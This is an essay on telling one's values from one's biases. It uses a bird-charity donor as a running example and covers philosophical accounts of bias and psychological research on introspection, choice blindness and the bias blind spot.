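# Telling one's values from one's biases: the limits of introspection and what any method must assume

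## What is the difference between a value and a bias?

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and that properly counts towards what is good or right by their own standards. A bias is a systematic influence that moves a judgement or choice away from the standard it ought to meet. Although the definitions are distinct, values and biases are hard to tell apart, because people learn much of what they value by watching how they judge and choose, and biases shape those judgements and choices too. Someone who notices a consistent tendency in her own decisions may have discovered a value or a bias. Economists face this difficulty when they ask the public what a clean river is worth, and philosophers face it when they base a moral theory on what seems right to them.

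Suppose a charity asks a donor to help pay for covers over waste-oil ponds, where migrating birds land and die. She would give $50 to save 2,000 birds. When a friend asks what she would give to save 200,000, she thinks about it and finds she would still give about $50. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) put such a question to shoppers near Atlanta and found that the sums people offered did not rise with the number of birds.

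She offers $50 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000, which is two and a half cents a bird in the first case and a fortieth of a cent in the second. Two explanations fit this equally well. Perhaps she has made an error by failing to take the number in, since if one bird's life matters, a hundred times as many lives ought to matter a good deal more. Or perhaps she has learnt that she cares about helping when animals are suffering, and that the number of animals never mattered to her.

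### The terms

The donor has noticed a *concern*, which is anything a person finds mattering to them in a judgement or choice, before anyone has decided whether it is a value or a bias. If we call her concern a value, we claim that she cares about helping for its own sake, and also that helping properly counts, whatever the number. Accounts of "properly" differ, and much of the disagreement about how to separate values from biases is about what that word means.

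People also care about things as means. Almost everyone, for example, wants money only for what it buys. Caring about something as a means depends on a belief about the facts. Suppose the donor mainly wants a thriving flock and believes that 2,000 survivors are enough to restore it. Her flat $50 makes sense given that belief, and an ornithologist could tell her whether it is true. A comment on *Scope Insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out a similar complication. Saved birds breed, and a habitat has room for only so many, so the number rescued is a poor guide to the number alive some years later. If the donor instead cares about helping for its own sake, no fact about flocks will show that she is wrong.

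A *preference* is a ranking of one thing above another. Economists infer *revealed* preferences from what people choose, assuming they choose rationally, and take *stated* preferences from what people say, assuming they report accurately. Both the donor's cheques and her survey answers would show that she ranks saving 200,000 birds barely higher than saving 2,000. Neither method can help with her worry, because each assumes that she hasn't made the kind of mistake she is worried about.

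Suppose she answers the question on ten evenings and names sums between $40 and $60, in no particular order. That scatter is *noise*, error that varies without pattern and averages out over many judgements. Averaging would not remove her indifference to number, because it affects her answer in the same direction every evening.

She will probably try to settle this by *introspection*, which means learning about one's own mind in a way that an outside observer cannot. *Calibrating Introspection* gives everyday examples, such as judging that one has a pounding headache or is ravenously hungry. Asking herself whether the number of birds came into her thinking looks similar, though it may well be harder.

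### Chocolates

In *Three anchorings*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the same puzzle with chocolates. An experimenter has buyers think of the last two digits of their social security number, asks whether they would pay that amount, and then asks what they would actually pay. The price they name drifts towards the digits, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Armstrong expects that, without the digits, people would still offer a very rude seller less than an ordinarily polite one for the same chocolates. He also expects the price to change if the seller stays the same but one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. He ran no experiment on rudeness or taste, but few readers will doubt his guesses.

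In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. An observer who had only the details and the prices would have no reason to treat the digits differently from the taste.

Yet almost everyone does treat them differently. Armstrong remarks that nobody defends the influence of the digits by claiming that people really value paying sums close to numbers they have just heard. He expects nearly universal agreement that taste is a preference (the words are close to synonyms). People are more likely to disagree about the rude seller. The seller's manners don't make the chocolate any worse, but a purchase is also an interaction between two people, and some would say that manners ought to count in it.

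Armstrong is encouraged by how often people agree about which influences are values and which are biases, since this suggests that they have similar mental models of one another. The agreement is good evidence that people sort influences in a shared way, but weaker evidence that they sort them correctly. People also don't agree in the same way about the rude seller, and the donor's case is more like that one than like the digits or the taste.

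### Several things called bias

Part of the trouble is that "bias" covers more than one kind of thing. In *Varieties of Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) imagines a woman, Mary, who applies to study mathematics. One evaluator, Mr. T, has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking, and he rejects her. Another, Ms. O, sincerely professes equality but also rejects Mary because she seems less suitable, for reasons that Ms. O never puts into words and that would not survive scrutiny. Mr. T's bias is a false belief that he would defend in public, whereas Ms. O has no such belief, only an automatic association.

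Other biases are even less like beliefs. Some are faults in a person's procedure, as when she works out only the consequences of a decision that she has time for, or relies too heavily on whatever information comes to mind. Weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia, gives short-term wants more weight than the person herself thinks they deserve. Other biases are changes in a person's preferences. If a recommendation system keeps showing a man slightly stronger versions of what he already agrees with, he may end up wanting things he would once have found repellent. A prejudice can also have exactly the form of a preference, as with an instinctive dislike that the person would rather not have.

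The donor's $50 has several possible explanations. She may believe, wrongly, that 2,000 is nearly all the birds there are. She may have pictured one bird covered in oil and chosen an amount based on that picture. She may think that 200,000 birds deserve $500 but be reluctant to give that much. Or years of appeals about individual rescued animals may have led her to care about individual animals and nothing larger. Learning the real number of birds would correct the false belief, and a minute of arithmetic might correct for the picture. But if the appeals changed what she cares about, there is no false belief or skipped step to correct, and it is much less clear why "bias" is the right word.

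Many theorists define a person's real preferences as those that would remain if her biases were removed. If they also define a bias as whatever leads her away from her real preferences, the definitions are circular and explain neither term. They need to define at least one of the two without relying on the other.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, explains bias in terms of norms. An excerpt from his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) in Princeton Alumni Weekly traces the word to lawn bowls, where players rolled a ball with a lead weight in one side so that it curved away from a straight path. Kelly keeps the idea of a steady pull to one side but replaces the straight path with a norm. He writes that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review of the book).

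The word "systematic" excludes noise. Kelly imagines an incompetent basketball referee who, when a defender steps into an attacker's path, penalises one or the other at random, regardless of team. This referee is bad at his job but not biased. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds with a referee who *always* penalises the attacker in this situation, whichever team he plays for. His errors have a pattern, so Kelly must count him as biased, but the reviewer thinks he is clearly just incompetent. People who make the same mistake every time they do long division raise the same problem. Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, a sharpened version of the concept for theoretical use, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large for that. Kelly's wide sense is still the useful one for the donor, because averaging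 doesn't remove a patterned error, whether or not people would ordinarily call it a bias.

Whether an inclination is a bias depends mostly on which norm applies. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a mother at a public pool who can save only one of two drowning children. She saves a stranger's son and lets her own daughter drown, because the boy has better prospects and she wants to suppress her bias and act impartially. Most people would find this appalling. If she were the lifeguard, employed to protect every swimmer alike, they would think the choice tragic but not callous. The pull towards her daughter is the same in both versions, but it is a bias only if she is the lifeguard, because lifeguards and parents are subject to different norms.

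So an influence is not a bias until someone names the norm it departs from. Kelly adds that the norm must be genuine, not merely conventional or statistical, which stops people from inventing a norm to condemn whatever they dislike. As a result, arguments about bias tend to become arguments about which norms are genuine. Johnson describes the accuser as applying the standard she thinks is correct, while the accused judges himself by his own standard and finds nothing wrong. That is probably why people disagree about the rude chocolate seller. Someone who thinks a price should depend only on the chocolate will see a bias, while someone who thinks it may depend on the whole transaction will not.

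Johnson and Louise Antony hold that a bias need not be a fault. On their functional account, a bias is whatever lets a mind or a program settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for instance, works as if light comes from above, so people see a shaded circle on a page as a bump and not a hollow. Without such assumptions, nobody could get from a flat image to a world with depth. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as choices among conclusions that the evidence leaves open. Berker objects in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that even Kelly concedes too much when he allows "bias" a second, non-pejorative sense.

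The donor doesn't need to settle that dispute. On the functional account, her indifference to number may well be a bias, but she still has to find out whether it is a bad one. Johnson grants that the account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad, and that theory will have to include norms.

One candidate for the norm that applies to the $50 comes from economists who run surveys like the one about the birds. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, note that researchers often treat sensitivity to scope (people offering more money for more of the good) as a necessary condition of a valid study. This is a norm for a measuring instrument, though. A survey meant to put a price on dead birds has arguably failed if the price does not depend on how many died, but it does not follow that a person has failed if the amount she gives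 does not depend on it. She has a bias if the right norm for her is that each bird's life counts as much as any other's, but she may have none if the norm is that she should do her fair share when someone asks for help.

Norms can also conflict, so the same act can be right by one and wrong by another. In an example from *Public Discourse*, terrorists threaten to murder a referee's family unless he fixes a championship game. His calls would be biased under the rules of basketball, but he ought to make them anyway.

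### Outcomes and processes

A quicker answer is that values concern outcomes, or how the world should turn out, while biases are quirks in the process by which people try to get it there. This fits the case of the chocolates rather well, because taste is part of what the buyer gets, while the digits only interfered with the pricing.

But people value some processes for their own sake. Most think that a plainly guilty defendant should have a fair trial, even if the verdict would be the same without one. Someone may keep a promise to a friend who has since died, even though nobody will benefit and nobody would know if the promise were broken. A defender of the quick answer can stretch the word "outcome" to include "the promise was kept". But then "I paid a sum close to my digits" is an outcome too, and the rule no longer separates values from biases.

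Outcomes can be biased too. Ms. O's bias shows in who gets the place. Kelly also separates biased processes from biased outcomes, and *Public Discourse* illustrates the difference with a pollster who interviews only the residents of one small Californian city. That is a biased way to sample a country, but the result is unbiased because the city happens to be perfectly representative. The quick answer has a more direct fault in the donor's case. She suspects that she values helping, which is something she does, and a rule that counts only outcomes as values would make her wrong by definition.

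### What moved her, and whether it should count

The donor therefore has to find out what moved her and whether it should count. The first question is about causes. Perhaps the number of birds had some small effect on her figure, or perhaps the picture of an oiled bird or the sum she usually gives to charities fixed it. A psychologist could help her find out by changing one detail at a time, as in the chocolate cases. The second question is about norms, and no experiment on the donor will answer it without a premise about what ought to count.

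These two questions are easy to confuse because in familiar cases we answer the second so quickly. A buyer who learns that his social security number raised the price he would pay will reject the influence at once, but only because he already thought it should not matter. The mother at the pool knew what drew her to her daughter, but she was mistaken about whether it should count. The donor could make the opposite mistake, firmly believing that numbers should count without ever noticing that they do not affect her decision.

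Kelly goes further in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024). He argues that introspection is an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, and not just because of how human psychology happens to work. Not even God, he writes, could have made creatures who do it reliably. This claim is easier to accept once we separate the question of what influenced a judgment from the question of whether it should have. If a bias is a departure from a genuine norm, then introspection can at most show a person the influence and whatever norm she happens to hold. The donor might see clearly that a picture of one oiled bird led her to give $50, and she would still have to work out whether it should have.

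## How much can people see of what moves their judgements?

The donor may not be able to see even that much. If she asks herself why she settled on $50, an answer will probably come within seconds, perhaps that she pictured a bird covered in oil and wanted to help. She will feel that she has observed this reason in her own mind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people in her position usually infer a likely reason, much as a stranger would, and mistake the inference for an observation.

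Nearly fifty years later, researchers still disagree about how far this is true. Some of the best recent evidence goes against it, at least for certain kinds of choice, so it matters whether the donor's choice is one of them.

### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson changed one detail of a situation, measured what difference it made, and asked people what had influenced them. In their best-known study they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings, told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey, and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People still chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When they explained their choices, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked outright whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried about the interviewer. (Nisbett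 and Wilson came across the effect by accident, while trying to find out whether the smell of a garment mattered. Their guess is that shoppers hold off on the first things they see.)

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learnt "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When someone suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these reports did not match the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the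 number of people who did was more than twice the number the words could plausibly have affected.

A third study bears more directly on values. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks and accent were the same in both, yet most who saw the cold version found them irritating. They also insisted the accent and looks had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent. A student who tried to learn her values from this judgement would mistake her objection to how he treated people for an objection to foreign accents.

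People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, but those who hadn't read it rated the impact just as high.

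### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer "why did you do that?" by consulting a theory about what causes what. People learn some of these theories from their culture and others from watching themselves and other people. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that none of his enemies was there. His answer may well be true, because such theories often are, but that wouldn't show that he observed the cause of his enjoyment.

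One way to test whether people have private access to what influences their judgements is to compare their accounts with those of outsiders. If someone who knows only the outline of a situation can say what influenced a person as accurately as the person can, private access has added nothing. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows ran this test with the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file said how they thought such facts would affect their own judgements.

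On intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the observers' guesses at 0.98. Both groups could draw on common knowledge of what is supposed to make a person look intelligent. On the other three judgements the readers did no better than chance, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly. The readers and observers agreed closely with each other on all four judgements, even where both were wrong.

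This result is less damning than it looks, because the design could not have picked up much private knowledge. Each correlation rests on five points, one for each fact, and each point is a group average. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could calculate how much the coffee had swayed her in particular. If the coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, and each reader knew which way she had been swayed, the averages would have hidden that knowledge.

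Still, the comparison with observers gave later researchers a standard. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People can fail to notice that the choice they are explaining is not the one they made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead. According to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected when the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice by features that only the swapped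 face had. Others described features of the face they had really chosen, which were missing from the picture in their hands. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*, and they call a sincere but false or ungrounded explanation of one's own choice *confabulation*.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that researchers have compared the reasons people give for swapped and real choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion, and found no significant difference.

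Few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier, so the next step was to test moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the group rated general principles and half rated issues then in the Swedish news. When a respondent turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning beside the unchanged ratings. A woman who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter checked that this was her view and asked her to explain it.

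Each person faced two reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Respondents corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed news issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. The accepted reversals had moved people's opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so indifference does not explain the result. Nearly a third of the reversals went uncorrected even where the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong corrected no more reversals than anyone else, although politically active respondents corrected more of those on the news issues. Many who accepted a reversal then argued coherently, and without hedging, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

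Results from party politics are more mixed. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina. This did not affect how people intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish experiment had found that it could. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. In the United States, false feedback about their survey answers made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people treat their answers as evidence about themselves and infer their reasons from them, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's proposal.

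But people may notice more than they report. Someone holding the wrong picture may think she made a mistake, or may not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this on a computer, without sleight of hand. Their 64 participants chose between pictures, and the computer swapped the chosen picture on eight trials. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards the participants tried to identify the swapped trials. They had often noticed a swap without saying so, and their pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not they reported anything.

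If Grassi and colleagues are right, some participants who seemed to be confabulating knew they were defending the wrong picture and did so out of politeness. I would put more weight on what the participants later identified than on their pupil responses, because pupils might react to a mismatch that the person never consciously registers.

Hall and colleagues also asked participants at the end whether they had suspected anything, and on the news issues participants reported only about 1% of the reversals at that point. So unreported noticing may be more common with pictures than with moral statements, but the published rates of blindness are best read as upper limits.

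Even on the less dramatic reading, people can produce a reason on demand for something they did not choose, and it sounds like any other reason. So the donor can't assume an explanation is true just because it comes to her easily. It may still be true, since someone who explains why she picked a face she really did pick may be reporting accurately, in much the same words as someone who is making it up.

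### Stricter tests of awareness

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. They conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data do not hold up once one allows for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what the experimenter wants to hear. They also objected to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access, since two people can reach the same answer by different routes.

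Whether people appear to be aware of an influence can depend on how thoroughly the experimenter questions them. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, which Nisbett and Wilson review, people said whatever words came to mind while the experimenter murmured "uh huh" after, say, every plural noun. They began to produce more plural nouns, and the early investigators reported that they had no idea why. Later investigators questioned people at greater length and found that everyone who had learnt the pattern was aware of it. Defenders of the original claim replied that the questioning itself had given people the idea. But when investigators disguised the connection by leading participants to believe that they were the experimenters, even extensive questioning revealed no awareness.

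*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection to the stocking study. It argues that people introspect on the decision process itself, whereas the study tested whether they knew what had caused that process. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the knit of each pair and chose the one that seemed finest, without knowing that its position had made it seem so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help the donor, who wants to know what moved her.

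Ben Newell and David Shanks published a critical review of research on unconscious influences in 2014. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, cite it among the methodological criticisms of earlier work on awareness in choice. They add that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone decides by weighing every feature of every option. Many people take shortcuts instead. If a researcher fits the wrong model to a person's choices, that person's accurate description of how they chose will look like a mistake.

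### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this problem. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing how each option scored on nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not mention that they would have to describe it later.

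Afterwards each person reported how much she had cared about each attribute. The researchers then worked out the same thing from her choices. In the fullest version of their model, the value of a home is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives it, from −1 to 1. The home with the higher value is more likely to win, though not certain to. The fitted weights are those that best account for her hundred choices. Because the experimenters varied the attributes themselves, the weights reflect what actually moved her, so far as the model is right.

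The model also allows for three shortcuts. A person may judge by a single attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or consider which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods, including full weighing. Only 40% of participants used full weighing.

| Study | People | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used a single attribute | Named their full method correctly |
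|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Random guessing would identify the full method one time in six. The correlations are high, and little of that is due to people who relied on one attribute and said so. Participants also knew more than which attributes they had ignored. For the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

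Few specialists expected this result. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the share of people who would name their full method.

Nisbett and Wilson would not have accepted accuracy alone as evidence of awareness, so two further studies added observers, bringing the total number of participants to 1,144. Each observer watched all hundred choices of one earlier participant and then described how that person had chosen. Only the observers were paid more for greater accuracy, but the deciders' correlations were still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders were also more likely to name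 the correct method. Outperforming observers in this way counts as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard.

This is still not quite proof of introspection. A decider might remember choosing a flat years ago, or have a theory about herself ("I'd hate a small home") that the observer doesn't share. Morris and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their deciders had no advantage. They suggest a better test, using a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and seeing whether they can report the change. That test would be much closer to the stockings study.

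People's accuracy in saying how they had chosen ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. No questionnaire about self-reflection or insight reliably predicted who would do well, and people who think of themselves as insightful were not noticeably more accurate.

### Choosing a school

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), published a year earlier, used a similar method and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Participants made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools, and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights inferred from their choices was between 0.47 and 0.54. The 202 parents of high-school-aged children in one study did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. If people had followed the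 weights they stated, they would have chosen a different school in about one in six to one in five cases.

Seven weights can't be inferred precisely from fourteen choices, so some of the mismatch is measurement error. To allow for this, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights required. Even for these simulated people, the correlation between stated and inferred weights averaged only 0.69 to 0.79. Real people's correlations were clearly lower, though the simulated figures are probably a little too high for a fair comparison, since the simulated people never had a lapse of attention.

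The figures of 0.86 and 0.54 measure different things, so they don't show that people understand their taste in homes better than their hopes for their children. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with her nine fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others really did. Suppose everyone cares more about graduation rates than about spending, and says so. This shared pattern raises the correlation within each person, even if nobody knows how she differs from her neighbours, but it doesn't raise the correlation across people. A correlation of about 0.5 on this harder test suggests that people know a fair amount, but far from everything, about their own priorities.

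### The donor's $50

The old and new findings conflict less than the conclusions psychologists have drawn from them. Nisbett and Wilson said they had not tested people who had been told to attend to their own thinking. Morris and colleagues did tell people to do this, and showed them every attribute in a table for at least seven seconds. Each attribute was also a respectable reason for choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when an influence is easy to notice and plausible as a cause. They seem to have been wrong to hold that such accuracy never draws on anything private.

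The new studies largely did not test the blind spots found in older ones. Morris and colleagues shuffled which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a participant could describe her weights perfectly without knowing that she leaned slightly towards the home on the right.

The donor's case has elements of both. She could plainly see the number of birds when her friend asked the question, and it is an obvious reason to give more. If she says the number didn't enter her thinking, she is probably right, and her flat $50 supports this. If she says it did, she may be crediting an influence because it seems suitable, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did.

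The influence that set the figure at $50 is much more like the one in the stockings case. It might have been the image of a single bird, the sum she usually gives to charities, or the fact that a friend was asking. Nobody gave her a table of these influences, and some of them would be embarrassing to admit. In one study Nisbett and Wilson describe, students estimated how people in general would behave after hearing how one person had behaved. They reported relying on that one case to the same moderate degree whether it had swayed their estimates heavily or not at all. Nisbett and Wilson also cite Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on people who overhear someone in distress. The more bystanders there were, the less likely each was to help, yet participants persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them.

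So the donor can probably tell that she ignored the number, but she should trust her account of what influenced her instead much less. She also has very little to check that account against, because she has made only one decision, or two if she counts her answer to her friend. Morris and colleagues needed about a hundred choices to estimate one person's weights, and Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position only by comparing the choices of many shoppers.

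## Why does a bias feel like a value from the inside?

Suppose that, despite these obstacles, the donor could obtain a complete and accurate record of what produced her $50 offer. She usually gives charities $30. The picture of an oiled bird added $15, being asked by a friend added $5, and the number of birds added nothing. Each entry is a fact about what she would have offered in different circumstances. Without the picture, for example, she would have offered $35.

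She would then know everything about how she arrived at her figure, but she still couldn't tell from that whether her friend ought to have made a difference of $5. A request may deserve more weight when it comes from a friend, or a charity's claim on her may have nothing to do with who passes it on.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) lists fourteen biases for people to rate themselves on. One is the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, such as thinking it worse to testify falsely that someone is guilty than to withhold testimony that someone is innocent. Many moral philosophers defend this distinction. Two people might learn that it sways their judgements by the same amount and still disagree about whether it is a mistake or a principle, without either of them missing a fact about her own mind.

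The donor could add her own attitudes to the record. Suppose she approves of the $15 attributed to the picture and disapproves of the $5 attributed to her friend. To conclude that the picture should count, she also needs the premise that her approval determines what should count, and the record doesn't contain that premise. Her approval also has causes, which may include the same charity appeals that put the picture in her head.

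Spencer Greenberg, who founded a company that makes tools for better thinking, would probably object that she already has her answer. His talk *Intrinsic Values* (Greenberg, 2018) treats a person's intrinsic values, the things she cares about for their own sake, as an empirical fact about her brain. A complete record would contain those values, but it would also contain any prejudice that served no further purpose, and she could still ask whether to let that prejudice count. Greenberg says that reflection can expose "bugs in your value system", but calling something a bug requires a standard to judge it by.

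Nobody has such a record. In ordinary life, people seldom ask whether an influence should count, and it usually seems to them that it should.

### Biases that change how things seem

A bias feels like a value partly because many biases change how good or bad something appears. The students who disliked the cold teacher in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment heard his accent as unpleasant, and didn't notice that their dislike of him was affecting how it sounded. Similarly, the halo effect, the tendency to think better of attractive people in other respects, makes a handsome man seem capable without the observer reasoning from his looks to his ability.

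The psychologist Emily Pronin compares this to an optical illusion in her chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, edited by Zanna (2009). People trust introspection much as they trust their eyes, and an illusion looks like any other sight. A similar effect appears in studies of buyers and sellers that Pronin (2006) reviews in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*. Sellers thought their goods were objectively worth more than buyers did, and each side blamed the disagreement on the other's greed.

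People also experience their values through how good or bad things seem. When the donor considers the birds, helping them seems worth about $50, and it would seem so whether a value or a bias had set the amount. She can't tell which it was from the feeling alone, so she has to interpret it, and an experiment in Pronin's chapter shows how easily that interpretation can shift.

Students at a selective American university read that it might deduct 20% from the scores of applicants from the north-eastern states, and 91% opposed this. The questionnaires were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that others had found the colour irritating. North-eastern students who had not heard this remark took their annoyance at the policy as a sign that they were biased. Those who had heard it rated themselves at the neutral midpoint of the scale, apparently because they blamed the paper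 for their annoyance.

The north-eastern students opposed the policy no more often than anyone else. Opposition was so high that a difference would have been hard to detect, but nothing indicates that their annoyance changed their verdict. So the students who felt biased may have been wrong about that as well. Their annoyance might also have been a fair response to an unfair policy, in which case it expressed a value.

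### Looking inward for signs of bias

A person who suspects herself of bias will usually search her thoughts for a biased motive. If she finds none, she concludes that she is judging fairly. Pronin calls this heavy reliance on one's own thoughts and feelings the *introspection illusion*. The search fails because most biases leave no conscious trace. If she sincerely tried to be fair, she will also find her good intentions, which look like evidence of fairness.

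People don't extend the same trust to others. They judge other people's bias mainly by behavior, which helps to produce the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. In one experiment, Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave people a supposed test of social intelligence and told them all they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then rated how much their low score might have biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the validity rating. The more harshly a test-taker had judged the test, the more biased observers thought that person was (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' ratings of their own bias had a correlation of only 0.17 with how harshly they had judged the test, too small to distinguish from chance.

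Half of the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers' thoughts, which made no difference to their ratings. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had voiced any suspicion that they might be biased, so the recordings contained little evidence of bias.

Another experiment looked at political choices, which are closer to values. Californians voted on invented proposals that had no obvious political slant, such as raising the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles. The researchers randomly linked each proposal to the Democrats or the Republicans. Voters tended to follow their party, but they thought it had influenced them less than observers thought it had. Voters whose written thoughts showed that they had consciously considered the party's position were more likely to admit its influence. A voter who was swayed without consciously considering her party's position would have been aware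 only of her opinions about ports, and might reasonably have concluded that she voted as she did because she cared about shipping.

People even seem to define "bias" differently depending on whom they are judging. Pronin and Kugler described a gambler who had just seen red come up four times in a row. Of the people asked to imagine themselves as the gambler, 68% defined bias as thinking that black must be due. When the gambler was someone called Linda, only 42% did, and the rest defined it as placing a larger bet on black.

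Disagreement makes this worse. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue that the blind spot is more than self-flattery. People assume that they see the world as it is, which psychologists call naive realism, so they suspect that anyone who sees it differently is biased. In her review, Pronin adds that when people admit that personal experience has shaped their own side's views, they regard that experience as enlightening but the other side's as distorting. Someone who judges influences this way will take her own views for values and her opponents' for biases, whatever influences shaped them.

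### How large is the blind spot?

Scopelliti and colleagues measured the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They asked 661 Americans to rate how much they showed each of fourteen biases, and how much the average American did, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated themselves 1.48 points lower on average. About 85% rated themselves lower reasonably consistently, and one person consistently rated themselves higher.

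Some people are less biased than average, but those with larger blind spots did not seem to be. Among the 100 people who also took a broad test of decision-making skill, those with larger blind spots did no better and no worse. In a further study, Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of thirty household objects and then showed them someone else's guess. People with larger blind spots took less notice of that guess. If this carries over to values, the people surest that a concern is not a bias will be the least inclined to listen to a friend who thinks it is.

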